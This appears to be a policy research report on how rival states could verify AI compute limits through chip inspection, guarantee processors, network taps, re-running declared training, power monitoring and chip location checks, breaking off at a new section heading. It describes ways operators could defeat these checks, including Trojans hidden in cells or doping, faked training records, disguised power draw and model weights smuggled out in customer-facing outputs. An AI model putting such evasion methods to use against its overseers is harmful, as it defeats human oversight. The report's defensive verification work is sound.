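Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code. Software converts the code into a netlist, which lists the components and their connections, and then into a layout, the exact geometry of every layer. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the stencils through which it prints each layer on silicon. After manufacture, the chips still need testing, packaging, firmware and secret keys.

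Much of the research on hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip, assumes that the designer is honest and that someone alters the chip at the foundry or on the way there. The chip can then be checked against the designer's layout. But Huawei, which designs chips, and SMIC, which makes them, answer to the same government, so the layout might already contain a Trojan, or the masks might differ from the layout. Firmware could hide either change from software tests, and the factory could keep copies of the keys.

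The United States has this advantage to a lesser degree, since a foreign company, TSMC, makes Nvidia's leading chips. That would probably do little to reassure China, because TSMC would still be working to an American design.

Inspectors would have to establish that the chip matches its declared design and that the design contains no hidden functions. Chip companies already use laboratory methods suited to the first task when they investigate faults and patent disputes. The second task is closer to auditing software.

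### Comparing a chip with its layout

The usual method is delayering, in which a laboratory removes a chip's layers one at a time and photographs each with a scanning electron microscope. Software joins the photographs and compares them with the declared layout. Analysts then extract a netlist from the layout to check that the geometry implements the declared circuit and nothing else. They could instead rerun the design software to see whether it produces the same layout, but Baker and colleagues warn that this can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one modern design, and that the software may not give the same result twice.

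In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested on four real chips whether comparing photographs of a chip with its design file reveals changes. The chips came from successive manufacturing generations, whose names in nanometres (nm) roughly indicate how fine their features are. A red team created ten mismatches between each chip and its design file. Four imitated adding a cell, a small standard circuit such as a logic gate, and six imitated replacing one cell with another. The 40 changes affected about 0.001 per cent of the 3.4 million cells. A blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer and used software to search for the changes.

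| Generation | Area examined | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The blue team found every added cell but missed three replacements, which were all on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, says machine learning could probably find the changes they missed.

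An AI chip is far larger. The Ascend 950 has two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 400 mm² each. At the speed of the 28 nm test, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to photograph a single layer of both dies. At the same error rate, the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. A hundred microscopes could photograph that layer in under two weeks. But the Ascend 950 is made with a 7 nm-class process, which produces much finer features, so checking it would require more and sharper images.

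### Changes that look like the original

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* placed its changes at random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same photographs to count such cells. For each type of cell, they combined 50 examples to cancel out noise and recorded the positions of the vertical metal contacts. This method caught all 40 original changes, including the three that the blue team had missed.

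Dorschel and colleagues also found cells that do different jobs but look the same or nearly the same in the photographs, in all four generations. The 28 nm chip had five pairs with identical patterns of contacts. Most were opposites, such as a cell that passes on a signal and one that flips it. This method could not tell those pairs apart even with better microscopes, because their patterns are the same. The researchers expect the problem to get worse in more advanced generations, though they tested nothing newer than 28 nm.

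To show what such a swap could do, they altered the layout of a small open-source processor. Two substitutions in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, disabled the check on which programs may use privileged functions, so any program could read secret keys or bypass secure boot. They did not manufacture the altered chips. This crude Trojan would become obvious once an ordinary program tried something forbidden. A Trojan that waited for a secret trigger would need more substitutions.

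If the designer cooperates, the problem can be fixed with little effect on the chip. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine types of cell involved in the identical 28 nm pairs, their processor grew by 0.013 per cent and barely slowed down. An agreement could require the same of governed chips. The foundry would still have the barred cells, but any it slipped in would look different from the cells around them.

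Designers can also leave a foundry less room to add malicious circuits (Trojans). In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025), four teams with 23 chip designers hardened layouts before manufacture, while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Such defences protect an honest designer from a dishonest foundry, so they would do little where both work for the same government.

Besides swapping cells, a state that controls the foundry could alter the doping, the small quantities of impurities that make a transistor conduct as required. This would leave the wiring and the shapes of the transistors unchanged. Georg Becker and colleagues described the attack in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013). Using a design based on Intel's random number generator, they showed that altered doping could reduce the difficulty of guessing its output from 128 bits to 32, while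 the output still passed standard tests of randomness. The chip's maker could then guess secret keys created with such a generator.

*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), by Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues, showed that an electron microscope can distinguish all the relevant types of doping once a chip is stripped down to its contact layer. Becker and colleagues had assumed that microscopes would miss the difference. Sugawara's team calculated that photographing the contact layer would take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a layer of wiring. Dorschel and colleagues expect good images of doping across a whole die to be costly and difficult to get. They excluded doping attacks from their study because "no practical defenses are feasible" against an essentially unrestricted attacker. An inspected state with its own foundry is close to being such an attacker, so inspectors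 would have to rely on examining a small area very thoroughly.

### Inspection without destruction

Delayering destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample and must infer that the chips still in use are the same. X-rays can image a chip in three dimensions without removing layers. In *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024), Tomas Aidukas and colleagues reached a resolution of 4 nm and could make out individual transistors in a commercial 7 nm chip, which is about the generation of SMIC's best process. They used the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

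The X-ray method is very slow over large areas. Aidukas and colleagues recorded about 14,000 volume elements per second. At that rate, imaging 1 mm² of a chip to a depth of one micrometre would take about 35 years. X-rays are therefore suited to checking suspicious spots that other methods have found. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, adds that many people handle a chip on its way to and from an X-ray facility, and that X-rays do not show doping.

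Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, proposes a cheaper method that works on chips already mounted in a product. Silicon is transparent to infrared light at wavelengths slightly longer than the eye can see, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the chip. The back must be exposed, as it is in several common types of packaging. An AI chip's cooling equipment would also have to be removed, and inspectors would have to photograph the chip before it was sealed in a protective enclosure.

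Infrared images resolve details of about one micrometre, which is too coarse to show a single logic gate in a modern chip but fine enough to show memory blocks and other large structures. Huang would pair the images with self-tests that the chip runs on its own circuits. A Trojan could include extra circuitry to fake the correct results, but if the test were well designed, that circuitry would be large enough to show up in the image. This conclusion rests on a rough calculation for 28 nm chips, not an experiment, and chips with finer features would need a more elaborate test.

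Huang's blog post *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) extends the method to 22 nm, where infrared images can still show roughly how much memory a block holds. A designer could hide memory that software might never find and use it to store unapproved code. Huang's example is the Baochip-1x, a small processor whose circuit code is public and which comes on a board that costs $9.50 (CNX Software, *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)*, 2026). An owner can count the memory blocks in an infrared image and compare them with the published design.

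Inspectors could delayer a few chips to learn what a compliant one looks like, then photograph thousands more in infrared before installation. The photographs could reveal an extra block on a chip, but not a few substituted cells.

### Hidden functions in the declared design

If a declared chip design contained a hidden weakness, inspecting the chip under a microscope would reveal no discrepancy, because the chip would match the design. Aarne and Petrie cite a precedent for hiding a weakness in a published design. The US National Security Agency is suspected of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, specified a way to generate random numbers.

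Reviewers would need to read the circuit code, attack the design and, where possible, prove mathematically that it behaves as specified. Baker and colleagues think such proofs are currently practical only for narrow designs, though they expect AI to reduce the work. An Ascend 950 might have as many as 90 billion transistors, judging by its area and the density of SMIC's process. It would be far more realistic to review a small security block that holds the keys, checks the firmware and signs the reports than to review the whole chip. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra have published designs for such blocks.

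Petrie and Aarne note that spreading the security circuits throughout a chip makes them harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest putting the circuits in a dedicated block whose design the maker publishes. Different AI chips can use the same block, so reviewers need to study its internal logic only once.

Inspectors would also have to check the rest of the chip, because Baker and colleagues warn that the published block might be a decoy with no control over it. They would have to trace the block's connections to the firmware memory, the processing units and the external links, and make sure that no other route bypasses it. If the block counts the operations of only 100 of the chip's 120 processing units, for example, its count is of little value.

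Much of an AI chip consists of the same unit repeated many times, so inspectors could examine one copy closely and use coarser images to count the others. They would also need to check the chip's declared speed, because understating it would give the inspected state undeclared capacity on every chip. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip's performance with that of known chips. For a more exact figure, inspectors could work out the number of operations per clock cycle from the scanned circuits and measure the clock speed from the chip's radio emissions.

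Focusing on the security block makes the laboratory work manageable. At the speed of the 28 nm test, imaging one square millimetre would take about 37 hours per layer, not counting any extra time for finer features. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues propose dividing the work among many copies of the chip, each ground down to a different layer. Laboratories could also photograph several copies of the same layer to help remove noise, or use microscopes with many beams. Together, these methods require more equipment and more destroyed chips.

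A few samples can expose a change made to a whole production run, but the inspected state could keep two sets of masks and send inspectors only chips made with the unaltered set. Inspectors should therefore draw samples from working data centres as well as from the factory, using the sampling arithmetic given earlier to decide how many to take.

The amount of inspection needed also depends on the number of separate designs. The two versions of the Ascend 950 have different memory but share a processor die, so one full examination of that die would cover about 70 per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The older 910C, Cambricon's chips and the Ascend 960 would each need their own examination. If inspectors found a fault, replacements would be slow to arrive. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight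 months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC.

### Inspectors in the factory

Inspectors could also watch the chips being made. Aarne and Petrie propose this for guarantee processors, the small separate chips that would monitor AI chips. The factory's machines would be locked to the agreed design, and a representative of an international body would have to authorise any other design. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would keep at least one person on site. The factory would strictly control access and check its staff for links to intelligence agencies.

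Every finished guarantee processor would also undergo automatic tests by someone other than the manufacturer, at a testing site chosen at random. The chips would travel between sites in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it. Because chips would also be allocated to customers at random, as described earlier, an insider who altered some of them would not know who would test them or which data centre would receive them.

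Inspectors could start by checking the masks used to print the chips. Mask patterns are usually four times as large as those on the chip, which makes them easier to photograph, and one set prints many thousands of chips. Both states could compare the masks with the declared layout and lock them away between production runs. Inspectors would still need to test finished chips, because a factory could change the doping by adjusting a machine, without changing the masks.

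AI chips would be harder to oversee than guarantee processors. SMIC makes smartphone chips with the same family of processes, so locking its machines to one design would disrupt other business, and foreign inspectors would see products unrelated to the agreement. Overseeing production also can't cover chips that already exist. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei will have made about 2.3 million Ascends in 2025 and 2026, which inspectors could check only by sampling. A state might find it easier to admit inspectors to one new production line for small security chips than to its most advanced foundry.

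### Keys from an untrusted maker

Even a flawless chip is untrustworthy if its maker has kept a copy of its secret key. Baker and colleagues list two separate concerns: how to generate the keys securely, and how to stop a designer from abusing its usual power to approve firmware. They suggest that revoking keys could prevent permanent damage. But inspectors can revoke a key only if they suspect theft, and a manufacturer that had secretly copied the keys from the start might never give them reason to suspect it.

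The chip could generate its own key and release only the public half. That would keep the private half out of the factory's records, but the inspecting state would have to trust the chip's random number generator, a circuit that Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken. To reduce this dependence, each state could supply a secret random number, and the chip could combine the two into a key. Neither state could then work out the key from its own number. The states would have to do this at a station they both guard, before the chip went to a data centre.

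A Trojan could still compromise the combined key by ignoring the inspecting state's number or leaking the finished key. Inspectors could test for the first problem by choosing some finished chips at random. Both states would reveal their numbers for those chips only, and a laboratory would check whether the numbers produced the correct public key. A leak would be harder to find, because a chip could hide parts of its key in the random-looking portions of its signatures. Delayering chips and reviewing the security block would therefore still be necessary, however the states created the keys.

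Firmware approval would need similar treatment. If each chip required signatures from both states, neither could install new code alone. The inspecting state could also veto its rival's security updates. The inspected state might accept that power over a small reporting block, but probably not over all the software on its AI chips.

### What inspection would reveal

Detailed images would show a rival how the chip works and how good the factory is. China would risk American officials learning where SMIC's process is weakest and adjusting export controls accordingly. The United States would have more technology to lose, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Both countries would also worry that inspectors might find a security flaw and keep it for a future attack on the data centres.

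Baker and colleagues think these disclosures may do less harm than they first appear to, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs and because companies would be more confident in the security of their products. The argument is weaker for manufacturing methods than for a security block. A company can publish the block's design without revealing what makes its AI chip fast, but images of the processing units would reveal it.

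Some comparisons between a chip and its design may not require the full design. The design files that Puschner and colleagues released with their photographs were reduced versions, and Dorschel and colleagues could still search them for substituted cells. In an inspection, the photographs could stay in a room guarded by both states, and software could report only the places where the chip and layout differ. Such a report could confirm that the right cells are in the right places. Inspectors would still need the circuit's wiring and code to learn whether it contains a hidden function.

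The exchange looks reasonable for a few square millimetres of security circuits, but much less so for an entire AI chip. If the inspected state refused to show how those circuits connect to the rest of the chip, the inspecting state could not rule out a decoy. Baker and colleagues point out that the inspecting state can secure its own equipment more simply, by buying from suppliers it trusts and running the same calculation on devices from several of them.

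## Can separate devices watch chips that nobody trusts?

A state that cannot fully examine its rival's AI chips could assume the worst about them and gather evidence with separate devices. Such a device can be slow and simple because it does not have to match an AI chip's speed. Its design can be open for both states to study, and a factory can make it with an older process, whose larger features are easier to check under a microscope. Baker and colleagues add that states could fit many of these devices to existing machines and choose suppliers for their security, without delaying or redesigning the AI chips.

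The inspected state would also need assurance against spying and sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same open design, take apart a random sample of the devices and physically limit how much data each one can send out. Keeping the margin of error small might require a device for every AI chip, and one estimate put Nvidia's 2024 shipments of the H100 alone at 1.5 to 2 million. One device per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

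These devices can only infer a chip's work from outside, so the further they are from the chip, the less they can generally record.

### Guarantee processors

The guarantee processor in the FlexHEG proposal by Petrie and colleagues would sit closest to the AI chip, inside the same sealed enclosure and between the chip and everything else. It could read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, along with some of the chip's internal state. It would hold a secret key and use it to sign statements about what it recorded. To verify a cap on training runs, the processors in a cluster would combine their signed records and certify that training a model took fewer than the agreed number of FLOP, without revealing the exact total.

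The processor's position on the data path matters because anywhere else it would depend on what other components pass to it. Petrie and Aarne consider plugging such a processor into a spare expansion slot in a server, where it could read the AI chip's memory. But the readings might travel through several components that a sophisticated owner could alter to return false data. Nvidia's confidential computing also currently blocks third-party devices from reading that memory.

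Petrie and Aarne therefore favour the Interlock, a design that gives the guarantee processor direct access to the data path. The processor could then check the chip's inputs and outputs without trusting the chip's internal operation. It could also encrypt or hold back what leaves the chip, so the chip could not join a larger job without permission.

A promising place for the Interlock is the network interface controller, the card through which a server sends and receives data. Other firms might be able to replace this card without the AI chip maker's help. However, chips in the same server or rack exchange much of their data over separate, faster links that bypass the card. An enclosure could hold several AI chips and their links under one guarantee processor, but the processor would then have to check the whole group from the data entering and leaving it. Traffic within a rack matters for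 low thresholds such as the draft treaty's, which a single rack could reach.

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for major data-centre construction. They mention a prototype that measures power from outside the chip, which is much simpler than a processor that all of the chip's data must pass through.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data on a cable. States could place taps between chips, servers or racks, or where a data centre connects to the outside world. Taps between chips would record the most, but Baker and colleagues warn that this would require redesigning advanced networking hardware, some of which shares a package with the AI chip. Taps between racks are easier to install but miss all data that stays inside a rack.

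At every level, there is too much data for a tap to store in full. A link running at 100 gigabits per second carries about 1.1 petabytes a day. Two B300 GPUs would exchange about 44 petabytes a day at the speed Yin and Wang measured between them. A tap would therefore keep only a random sample, or hashes that inspectors could later compare with the operator's own copy.

Encryption hides the content of network traffic from a tap, leaving only its volume and timing visible. To expose the content, the operator would have to turn encryption off or share the keys, and either could weaken the operator's security. Confidential computing relies on encryption, so Baker and colleagues suggest using it only for occasional tests on a small share of the hardware.

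Even if inspectors could read the traffic, they would have to confirm from it that a cluster ran only the declared job, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem. Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder rule for chips that hold successive layers of a model. Data may pass only forwards through the layers, whereas ordinary training also needs data to pass backwards. The rule would probably need custom network equipment, and it is unclear how easily an operator could get around it.

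A tap that can also send data could run a different test. It would fill most of a cluster's memory with random numbers and then request them back. If the numbers came back intact, the cluster would have had little memory left for a hidden model at that moment.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of the data centre that needs no processor trusted by both states. The inspecting state's processor hashes all data entering or leaving. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of what that processor sends out, so the operator can check that only hashes reach the inspectors. Another component overwrites the parts of each packet where the operator could hide a message. When it needs random values, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the component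 combines the two. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries as little information as possible.

The gateway is meant to keep the results of a forbidden training run from leaving the building unnoticed, not to stop the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues found that an operator could still get the results out by hiding them in the answers a model gives to customers. They estimate that each token of an answer could hide about 0.1 bits. In the worst case, with 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would carry only about a kilobit a day.

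The gateway must also be the only way for data to leave, which requires guards against radio signals, signals in the power supply and people carrying storage devices out. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the design in software but have not built the device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Rerunning part of the declared work

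A hash proves only that the operator has not changed a record since making it. To find out whether the record is true, inspectors can use re-execution, which means running part of the declared work again. For a training run, it takes four steps:

1. *Commitment.* The operator saves checkpoints, or snapshots of the model's weights, at intervals during training. It gives the inspecting state hashes of the checkpoints, the training data and the code.
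2. *Random choice.* The inspecting state picks a segment between two neighbouring checkpoints, which the operator could not have predicted.
3. *Rerun.* The operator delivers the material for that segment to a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both states guard. The cluster checks the hashes and repeats the training from the earlier checkpoint.
4. *Comparison.* The segment passes if the new weights are close enough to the later checkpoint.

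Jia and colleagues proposed this kind of test, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. Shavit's 2023 plan for chips to log snapshots applied it to compute agreements. The same year, Choi and colleagues studied how an operator could fake the records and which extra tests would expose the fakes.

The results need only be close because computers round fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the chip, the software and the other jobs running at the time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large language model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with its random choices switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

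DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, checks a model's answers despite this noise. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the inspectors use the operator's seed, they should get nearly the same text. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. For the rest, DiFR measures how far the operator's token scored below the one the inspectors' copy picked, then averages these gaps over many tokens. The researchers set the tolerance from honest runs on different machines and measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

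In tests on three models of up to 30 billion weights, DiFR needed 300 tokens or fewer to detect almost perfectly when the operator had substituted a compressed 4-bit version. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. The operator only has to keep its records. Inspectors can process a finished answer three to five times faster than a model can generate it, so rechecking 1 per cent of a data centre's output would take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the chip time used to generate all of it.

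Karvonen and colleagues tested a simple form of cheating in which the operator adjusted the randomness of a compressed model to fool a more basic check. DiFR still caught it. A state would have more time and more ways to cheat, and differences in hardware would help it. When the honest runs came from two generations of Nvidia GPU, the standard version of DiFR could no longer detect the smallest changes in the 30-billion-weight model, although other ways of combining the scores could. Rivals would have to make a harder comparison, such as between a Huawei chip and an Nvidia one. The more those chips differ when used honestly, the wider the tolerance must be, and the more room there is to cheat.

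Inspectors could avoid some of this by rerunning the work on the rival's own type of chip, but a hidden function in those chips might falsify the rerun. Baker and colleagues suggest also converting the code to run on trusted hardware and checking that the results roughly agree. Inspectors could instead use software that imitates the rival's chip exactly, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it could cost about 10,000 times as much to run.

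### Results that reproduce although nobody did the work

A record can pass the rerun even if the operator never did the declared work. In the simplest trick Baker and colleagues describe, the "training" code overwrites the model's weights with values the operator computed earlier and hid in the data, so every rerun reproduces the checkpoints perfectly. An operator could also invent data, or order real data so that it pushes the weights towards a chosen result.

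Choi and colleagues proposed making the starting weights and data order verifiably random, which would defeat any trick that needs a particular order. They also showed that a model memorises the data it trained on most recently, so inspectors can check whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposed to have just trained on. These defences have had only limited testing. Random ordering also does not work when the model generates its own training data while it learns, as in much reinforcement learning.

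Another way to cheat is to join the records of two different runs. Only the segment at the join would be false. If the record had 1,000 segments and inspectors reran 20, they would have a 2 per cent chance of choosing the false one. They would do better to apply a quick test to every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

An operator's most damaging lie under a compute limit may be to exaggerate its permitted work. It could declare the same job several times, or submit code padded with useless calculations that it never ran, and use the chips' time for something else. Inspectors could look for duplicates and demand intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations the hardest of these tricks to counter.

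The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also describes a testbed of H100 servers at the start-up Lucid Computing. A government-funded team there attacks verification methods and publishes its findings, including the failures. The article gives no accuracy or overhead figures for either project. Results from the testbed would be especially useful because most published tests of these methods have used disguises the researchers devised themselves.

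### Recognising training from its power draw

Re-execution tests only what the operator declares. Inspectors could look for undeclared work on known chips by measuring physical effects that the operator cannot easily suppress, especially electricity use. Researchers have tried to recognise training from such measurements taken at three distances from the chip.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the power, temperature and activity readings that Nvidia GPUs already report. Collecting these readings does not slow the chip, but they pass through software that the owner controls, so the owner could falsify them.

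In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that weakness by clamping a probe around a GPU's power cables. Their classifier needed only five seconds of measurements. The clearest sign of training was a short drop in power while the chip updated the model's weights.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a power meter for a whole facility. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange corrections to the model. Power use therefore rises and falls about once a second, a steady rhythm that serving customers does not produce. The paper's software follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down.

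| Study | Where it was tested | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari: the chip's own readings | Nine Nvidia GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp: probe on power cables | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% of training detected; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues: facility meter | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of training runs detected in five minutes | 27% detected in five minutes; 87% within a day |

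These rates would still produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training, so 100,000 compliant chips would set off some 3,000 alarms. The facility meter's false-alarm rate was 1 per cent per five-minute window, or about three alarms a day. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per day. They used this test for the one-day figure in the table.

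Disguising a training run uses extra computing power. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The disguise that worked best against the facility meter varied the amount of work in each cycle. It did not slow the chips, but a small language model trained this way needed 93 per cent more compute to learn as much. A government with spare chips might accept that, but nobody has measured how much extra compute a large model would need.

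Batteries or other energy storage might also hide training without slowing it, by smoothing out the rhythm in power use before it reaches the meter. Data centres may install such equipment anyway to protect the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate full smoothing, but they suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips, which would require closer access.

The meter can be cheap, but an ordinary one might not be good enough, because the meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection in the simulation fell to about a third.

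Recognising training could help verify a selective halt, which permits inference but not training. It would be less useful for a cap, because permitted training would produce the same signal. Some ordinary computing also has a regular rhythm, and an operator could train with methods that do not synchronise all the chips.

### Counting operations from energy

For compute accounting, inspectors could estimate the chips' total work from their electricity use, since every operation takes energy. If the chips used more energy than the declared jobs could have used, they must also have run undeclared jobs.

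The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured it on Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The energy varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by a factor of 1.9 with the values being multiplied. Multiplying zeros, for example, takes much less energy than multiplying varied numbers. An operator could run its declared job on values that need little energy, without telling inspectors, and use the energy saved for hidden work.

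Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job uses. The most the operator could hide, also as a share of capacity, is the smaller of

h × (e₁ − e₂) / e₃ + b and (1 − h) × g

The left-hand expression is the limit set by energy, where e₁ and e₂ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, e₃ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The right-hand expression is the limit set by time, where g is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones.

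For declared work with 16-bit numbers and hidden work with 8-bit numbers, the measurements gave e₁ = 2.19, e₂ = 1.10 and e₃ = 0.51 picojoules, with b = 0.26 and g = 2. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both expressions equal about 1.16. The meter therefore could not rule out that the hidden work included more operations than the chip could perform with 16-bit numbers in the whole period.

That figure is pessimistic because it assumes that every quantity favours the cheat at once and that the hidden work is multiplying zeros, which is useless. But Kimpson and colleagues also carried out an attack, running pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The hidden work reached 41 per cent of the chip's capacity while the declared job used about 22 per cent.

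Re-execution would narrow the range, since inspectors could measure how much energy the declared job needs. Alone, it would reduce the worst case only to about 1, because the operator could save energy by changing the chip's clock speed and voltage. If inspectors also knew the clock speed, the worst case would fall to 0.34. No method of measuring clock speed from outside is ready for use, though an antenna near the rack might eventually work. With the clock speed known, and assuming that the hidden work resembles a real language model and the chip never cools to its lowest idle power, the worst case would be 0.059.

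In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, the total capacity over 100 days was 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Hidden work of 5.9 per cent would be 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for five training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or 51 at the draft treaty's ceiling. At 41 per cent, it would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as all the work the cluster declared. These figures scale up results from single A100s. Kimpson and colleagues have no formula yet for a whole facility, where the operator can choose how to spread the work. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter. An external meter would add uncertainty because its reading would include cooling and losses in the power supply.

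Energy accounting also assumes that the declared work took place. An operator who exaggerated that work could pass off the energy used by a hidden job as part of it. Re-execution is supposed to expose such lies, but some of its defences assume that the operator has little spare compute for preparing a convincing fake. Energy accounting is supposed to establish that the spare compute is limited, so defeating either method would weaken the other.

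Baker and colleagues accept that separate devices will probably leave wide margins of error. They consider the devices best suited to the early years of an agreement, when a small share of undeclared compute is not yet enough to do serious harm.

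## How would anyone know that a chip has gone dark?

A governed chip that stops reporting may have broken down, lost its network connection, or been shipped out for repair. It may also be training a forbidden model, either in a secret building or in its usual rack with its rules bypassed. The missing reports look the same to the inspecting state in every case. It has to notice them quickly and then find out the cause.

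### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a signed message that a chip sends at set intervals to show that it is present and still under its rules. One exchange could have four steps:

1. *Challenge.* The inspecting state's server sends the chip a fresh random number, as in an ordinary attestation.
2. *Reply.* The chip adds the time, a fingerprint of its firmware and a counter that rises by one with each reply, then signs the whole message with its secret key.
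3. *Check.* The server verifies the signature and the fingerprint, and confirms that the counter has advanced by exactly one.
4. *Deadline.* The server uses its own clock to decide whether the reply arrived in time, because an operator might tamper with the chip's clock.

A jump in the counter shows that the chip signed a reply the server never received.

A valid heartbeat proves only that something holding the key answered after the server sent its challenge. A chip with compromised firmware could still answer every hour and do forbidden work in between.

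A heartbeat also does not prove where the chip is. The operator could answer with an extracted key or use the relay attack described earlier. The relay attack does not require breaking into the chip, because most GPUs cannot contact an outside server themselves and rely on a CPU the operator controls to pass messages on.

### Location from signal delay

Relaying a signal takes time because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, can time a chip's reply and halve the round-trip time to get the one-way time. If the one-way time is T milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × T kilometres away.

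*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) gives an example with measured delays. Signals from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds to reach Osaka, so a chip with that delay would be within 933 km of Osaka and almost certainly outside China. Signals from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allows any distance up to 4,848 km, so the test could not rule out China.

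Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, which makes distance estimates rough. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. If inspectors correct for typical delays, an operator with a faster private fibre line can make a chip appear closer than it is. If they instead assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, no operator can do this, but IAPS expects that perhaps half of the chips whose locations were reported truthfully would fail the test.

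Using several landmarks gives a better estimate. A later document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research that located machines to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They report that Nvidia is developing this kind of location software and will release it first on its Blackwell chips.

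Locating a chip to within 100 km can help export officials check whether it has left Japan for China. It would help much less between rivals, because most of their chips would be on their own soil and a secret data centre could be 20 km from a declared one. Petrie and colleagues note that a landmark very close to the device could give a far more precise location. But to place a chip within 1 km, inspectors would have to know the chip's response time to within 10 microseconds. The landmark would also need protection from the inspected state. IAPS cites a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

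Accurate timing would not expose a decoy that holds a chip's extracted key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by small manufacturing differences instead. The test has the chip's processing units all try to update a shared counter at once, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. Among 24 Nvidia H200s, it identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one run and every time from two.

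But the fingerprint test could make location less certain. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1 per cent variation in running time could hide 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel also have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age or change temperature, or whether an attacker could simulate them.

### Licences that run out

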